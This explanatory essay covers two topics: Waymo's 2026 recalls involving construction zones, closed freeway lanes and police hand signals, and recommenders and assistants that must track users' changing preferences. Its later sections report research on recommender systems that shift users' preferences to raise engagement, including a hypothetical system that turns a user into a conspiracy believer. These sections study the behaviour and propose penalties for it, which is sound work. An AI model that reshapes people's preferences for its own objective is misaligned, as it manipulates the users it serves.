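The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons, joined by "and/or", so it is unclear whether one or both applied. The software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, and/or it didn't recognise the construction zone. The difference matters because a network that fails to recognise a row of cones may lack training examples, while software that recognises the cones but gives them too little weight may have a badly chosen priority. The Washington Times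 (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who described it as "freaking out" near a merge, which suggests that the car was reacting to something but doesn't identify what.

In its first filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised improvements in general terms, and its amended filing of 2 July lists them. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards and made a car slow down if it might already be inside one. Slowing down can't prevent the first mistake of entering a zone, but it makes the mistake less dangerous for workers and passengers. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

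The autumn counts come from the next recall filing, as described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). They begin on 1 October, so they don't cover the first three months after the update. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates a group of three entries on Route 101 to 5 November, and these are probably among the eight.

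California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo tried to pass police who were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway operations, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

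On 19 November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It was still developing a remedy, and the cars were staying off freeways in the meantime.

The incidents came in clusters, with five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake wherever the same scene occurs, whereas human drivers differ in skill and attention. Seven entries on one day may all reflect one confusing arrangement of cones, so they are much weaker evidence about how often construction zones cause trouble than seven entries at unrelated sites.

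### An officer's hand signals

After a collision, Waymo filed another recall on the same day, also for 4,488 vehicles, over junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. By early December, it was too soon to judge whether the update worked.

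An officer's signal overrides the traffic lights and still applies when a lorry briefly hides the officer. A policy that uses only the current camera image would lose the instruction while the officer is hidden. The public account fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the car remembered the signal and misjudged how long it applied. Simulated tests of new traffic rules don't show which explanation is right, because they mostly use fixed signs.

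### Miles driven and crash rates

Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology, and had reportedly driven 170 million by June 2026 (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, which gives 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Rivers cites a more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

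These figures are compatible with poor driving in rare conditions. Suppose a car crashes at a tenth of the human rate on ordinary roads but at ten times the human rate in some condition that makes up one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is

$$0.9999\times0.1+0.0001\times10\approx0.101$$

The car still has about 90% fewer crashes than human drivers, although it is ten times as dangerous as they are in the rare condition.

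Entering a closed lane doesn't count toward a crash rate unless the car hits something. Waymo's filings and statements record no collisions in the 24 freeway incidents. But even if the incidents were independent, that record would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per incident, at the 95% confidence level. The incidents came in clusters, so the uncertainty is larger.

Counting incidents per mile can mislead in a similar way. If Waymo spread its 70 million miles between July 2025 and June 2026 evenly, it drove about 12 million in the eight weeks of the school bus fault, or roughly a million miles per citation. How often the cars failed when they met a stopped school bus depends on how many they met. If a car meets one every 50,000 miles, the fleet met about 240 and the 12 citations represent 5% of them, but if a car meets one every 1,000 miles, the share is 0.1%. Citations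 also miss violations that nobody reported.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on where the cars drive. A company that withdraws its cars from freeways and flood-prone roads removes some of the hardest conditions from its future record. The withdrawal is sensible for safety, but a fair comparison must then count only human crashes on the remaining roads in the same weather.

The number of recalls is an even poorer measure, because the number of incidents behind each recall varies. Waymo issued one recall of its fleet after a single car entered floodwater and another after 13 incidents in construction zones. A company that monitors its cars closely and files early will also have more recalls than one that overlooks the same faults.

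### Temporary conditions and compounding error

In most of these incidents, a temporary condition overrode the road's normal rules. A stop arm is out for perhaps a minute, a lane may be closed for one night, and an officer may direct traffic only until a junction clears. Permanent maps don't include such conditions, and ordinary driving provides few examples of any particular combination of them. These combinations still caused trouble after more than 100 million miles, and fixing one version may leave others unresolved. Waymo improved its response to planned closures after the Phoenix incidents, but weeks later its cars entered closed lanes between cones.

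School buses and roadworks existed long before Waymo collected its data, so a failure involving them doesn't necessarily mean the environment had shifted, even if they are rare. Either the training data contained too few examples of them, which is a coverage problem, or the fault was elsewhere in the system. The filings don't give enough detail to tell which.

Measuring compounding error would require knowing whether a first mistake made later ones more likely. The Phoenix cars missed a closure sign and then drove into a construction zone, and their training data probably contain little normal driving in such zones. This sequence seems to fit compounding error, but a single failure to recognise the closure could also explain both the entry and the speed inside. The incident rate over time doesn't isolate the policy's own behaviour, because software updates, restrictions and remote staff also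 changed the system while the incidents accumulated.

When NHTSA asked about school buses, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users and an explanation of its decisions. With similar data from Phoenix, engineers could recreate the closed ramp in a simulator, start the car inside the construction zone and tell the software that the lane is closed. If the car then slowed down and left safely, the missed closure would be enough to explain the original failure. If it still drove badly, its unfamiliar position would be a likely cause, which would mean that the first mistake led to others.

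## Records of recommender systems and assistants under changing preferences

A stop arm or a row of cones is at least visible to a driverless car. A change of taste, like that of the reader who lost interest in football, may leave no trace in what a recommender or assistant observes. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, write the user's reward as

$$R(x,r;u_t)$$

where $x$ is a request, $r$ is the assistant's response and $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that time. The assistant receives $x$ and the earlier conversations, but never $u_t$. In their example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She then asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The question looks ordinary, so a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs raises no alarm, and the assistant answers in a style she no longer wants.

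A change in a user's preferences is environment shift if a new job caused it and policy-induced shift if the recommendations did. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as any difference between how preferences evolve with the system and how they would evolve if it did nothing. Nobody can observe the same person under both conditions, so ordinary logs rarely show which kind of shift took place.

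### How recommendations become training data

Suppose a reader clicks on half of the football stories and half of the cooking stories she sees. By chance, last week's log has 60 football clicks and 40 cooking clicks. The recommender retrains every week and shows the two topics in proportion to the squares of their click counts. Football then makes up 69% of her stories in the first week, 84% in the second and 96% in the third.

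The user's taste stayed the same, but she clicked on more football stories because she saw more of them. The recommender treated the extra clicks as a preference for football. Dividing clicks by stories shown would have revealed the mistake, since she clicked on 50% of the stories she was shown on each topic.

The loop can also change the taste itself. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe interest in a topic by a number $m$, which gives a click probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$. In their simulation, a click changes $m$ by a small amount $\delta$, and ignoring the story changes it by $-\delta$. The average change each time the topic appears is therefore

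$$\delta\,(2p-1)$$

When $\delta$ is positive, interest tends to grow if the reader clicks more than half the time and to shrink otherwise. With $\delta=0.01$, if each story changed interest by the average amount, 500 football stories would raise a click probability from 55% to about 89%, and 500 cooking stories would lower a click probability from 45% to about 11%. Chance variation in the early clicks can make a reader's interest grow or shrink.

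Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in a topic that keeps appearing eventually drifts arbitrarily far from where it started. This happens even if the recommender picks topics at random, though more slowly. The proof applies only when strong interest keeps strengthening itself, so it doesn't cover readers who get bored.

### Simulated users

Simulations can hold tastes fixed, which no platform can do with real people. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. When a recommender trained only once, similar users' choices briefly became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations. When it retrained at every step, their choices kept growing more alike without making them better off. The users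 who benefited least were generally those whose choices had converged most.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers, starting from real Amazon purchases. The customers took a recommended item with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves. Each customer's purchases became more varied, while total demand concentrated on fewer products.

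The same group partly reversed this result a few months later, after adding music data from Last.fm. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra variety appears only when customers who often follow recommendations are compared with those who seldom do, at the end of the simulation. Over time, each person's variety fell under every recommender, and how often people followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not its decline. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the simulated people choose on their own, because 80% of the options they consider are already popular or were chosen by them before.

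Barlacchi and colleagues cite two studies of real platforms. One found no short-term effect on political attitudes, and the other found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. These seemingly conflicting findings can both be right, since people can see extreme content without changing their minds.

### Dated ratings and listening histories

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) made changing preferences a central problem for recommenders. Koren used more than 100 million dated film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. This rise doesn't prove that people had started to enjoy films more. Koren notes that someone who once gave three stars to an average film may later give three stars to a disappointing one, and that several members of a household may share an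 account.

His solution was to let different parts of a rating change separately. In simplified form, the predicted rating of film $i$ by customer $u$ on day $t$ is

$$\hat r_{ui}(t)=\bar r+b_i(t)+b_u(t)+q_i^{\top}p_u(t)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the overall average, $b_i(t)$ is how far the film's ratings lie above or below it, and $b_u(t)$ is how generous the customer is that day. The last term matches the film's fixed characteristics $q_i$ with the customer's current taste $p_u(t)$. If a customer becomes stricter about everything, $b_u(t)$ falls and the estimate of her taste can stay the same. This approach gave the best accuracy reported on the Netflix data at the time.

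*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study from Spotify, measured how quickly a recommender goes out of date. The model was trained on listening histories up to the start of 2022 and then left unchanged. Its ranking accuracy fell to 97% of its initial level after a week, 92% after a month, 88% after a year and 69% after three years.

Changing taste explains only part of such losses, because new songs also come out and people listen differently in different seasons. The set of active users changes too. In data that *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) analyses, only 48.8% of one day's users had also been active the day before. The choice of test period also matters, as *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found with records from the book site Goodreads. Following the same listeners and songs would isolate changes in taste better than measuring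 overall accuracy does.

### Assistants and outdated preferences

*BeliefShift* (2026) points out that tests of assistants' memory have mostly checked whether a model recalls what a user said, not whether that is still true. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, lists changing preferences among the things current models handle badly.

HorizonBench tests whether models keep track of users' changing preferences. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. The model later chooses among five responses, and when a preference has changed, one of the responses usually fits the old preference.

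All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated response more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. It made up 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, rather than 25%. But accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so failure to update explains little of the low overall scores. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Li and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history.

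They also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Searching the history for passages similar to the question didn't help either. Such a search tends to miss the conversation about the new job, which never mentions how the user likes her questions answered.

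An assistant that always inferred a new preference from a life event would also make mistakes. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a large change in two to five of the six preferences. So in most cases an assistant would do well to keep the old preferences or ask whether they have changed.

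### Recent data, outcomes, exploration and questions

The usual response to drift is to give recent data more weight. If a reader clicks on one story a day and the recommender halves a click's weight every seven days, its estimate of the reader's preferences is about as precise as one from 20 equally weighted clicks. For a reader who divides her clicks evenly between two topics, the standard error of each topic's estimated share is 11 percentage points. Halving the weight every 70 days reduces the error to 3.5 points, but after a sudden change of taste it takes 70 days for new clicks to carry half the weight.

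Koren tried many rates of decay and got the best predictions with none, because old ratings still show which films appeal to the same people. The Spotify results are compatible with this, since the researchers added new data to the old instead of replacing it. Training on a random 20% of the new data recovered 38% of the accuracy lost after a year. With the same 20% limit, choosing varied histories that would move the model's parameters in a similar direction to the latest month's data recovered 72%. *RaSeRec* (2024) reports that withholding the newest 10% to 30% of the data usually lowered accuracy.

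Giving recent data more weight is a mistake if people's answers merely fluctuate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting the data when the change is genuine and using noise-tolerant training when answers are unstable. Old patterns can also return, as with Christmas music. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) therefore proposes testing how well a retrained model keeps old patterns and how quickly it learns new ones.

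A recommender can also check outcomes for drift. Suppose a reader's click rate on football stories falls from 60% to 20%. An alarm triggered by three or fewer clicks on ten football stories would catch 88% of such changes, but it would also go off for 5.5% of readers whose taste hasn't changed. Confidence based on the amount of data can't replace this check, because plentiful old data can mislead once preferences have changed, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains.

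A recommender records no outcomes for topics it has stopped showing. To detect that the football reader now likes cooking, it has to show her some cooking stories. If one of the 20 stories she sees each day is about cooking, it takes ten days to get ten results, and a reader who dislikes cooking gets a poor recommendation every day. Jiang and colleagues found that such exploration usually slows the narrowing of interests but can speed it up, because it helps the recommender find the topics that reinforce themselves fastest. They suggest constantly adding new items so that the system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones.

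Asking the user provides the sentence that helped the two newer models, but it interrupts the user. The answer can also go out of date, and people can't always say what they would enjoy.

### Penalising influence on preferences

Even with these responses, a recommender can still change people so that they become easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating this influence before deployment. They train a network on past recommendations and choices to infer how preferences change, then use it to simulate users interacting with a new recommender. They compare the resulting preferences with the users' initial preferences and with those they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for natural change.

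The new recommender then trains on the sum

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^{\top}u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses and each product measures how much a given set of preferences values it. The preferences are the current ones $u_t$, the initial ones $u_0$ and those under random recommendations $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. A recommender that makes someone crave what it offers raises the first term but may lower the other two.

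With equal weights, the simulated results were:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The extra terms reduced long-term engagement by about 30%. The improvement in the last two columns shows that training worked, but not that users were better off, because the recommender trained on those same measures. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they warn that real people's preferences may change in more complex ways. The method can also penalise good influence, such as helping someone to enjoy difficult music.

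### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement a system should follow when a person's preferences conflict over time. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She stated both wishes clearly, so detecting her preferences more accurately wouldn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

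In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100 because he now believes them. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximises total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at that step, turns him into a believer. Looking only one step ahead prevents this but encourages clickbait, because users lose trust only later.

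Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Preferences the system follows | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Those held at the end | Any influence counts as good if the person comes to approve of it |
| Those held at the start | The person can't legitimately change their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
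| Those held at each moment, with influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One set singled out as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All of them, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option |

The fourth row applies to Carroll and colleagues' own earlier idea of using natural change as a baseline. These examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

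*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing some influence on preferences but limiting how far they may move from a baseline, both at each step and in total. Designers would still have to choose the baseline and the limits. A limit based only on the size of the change also would not distinguish a student who learns to love mathematics from a gambler who learns to love slot machines if their preferences moved equally far.
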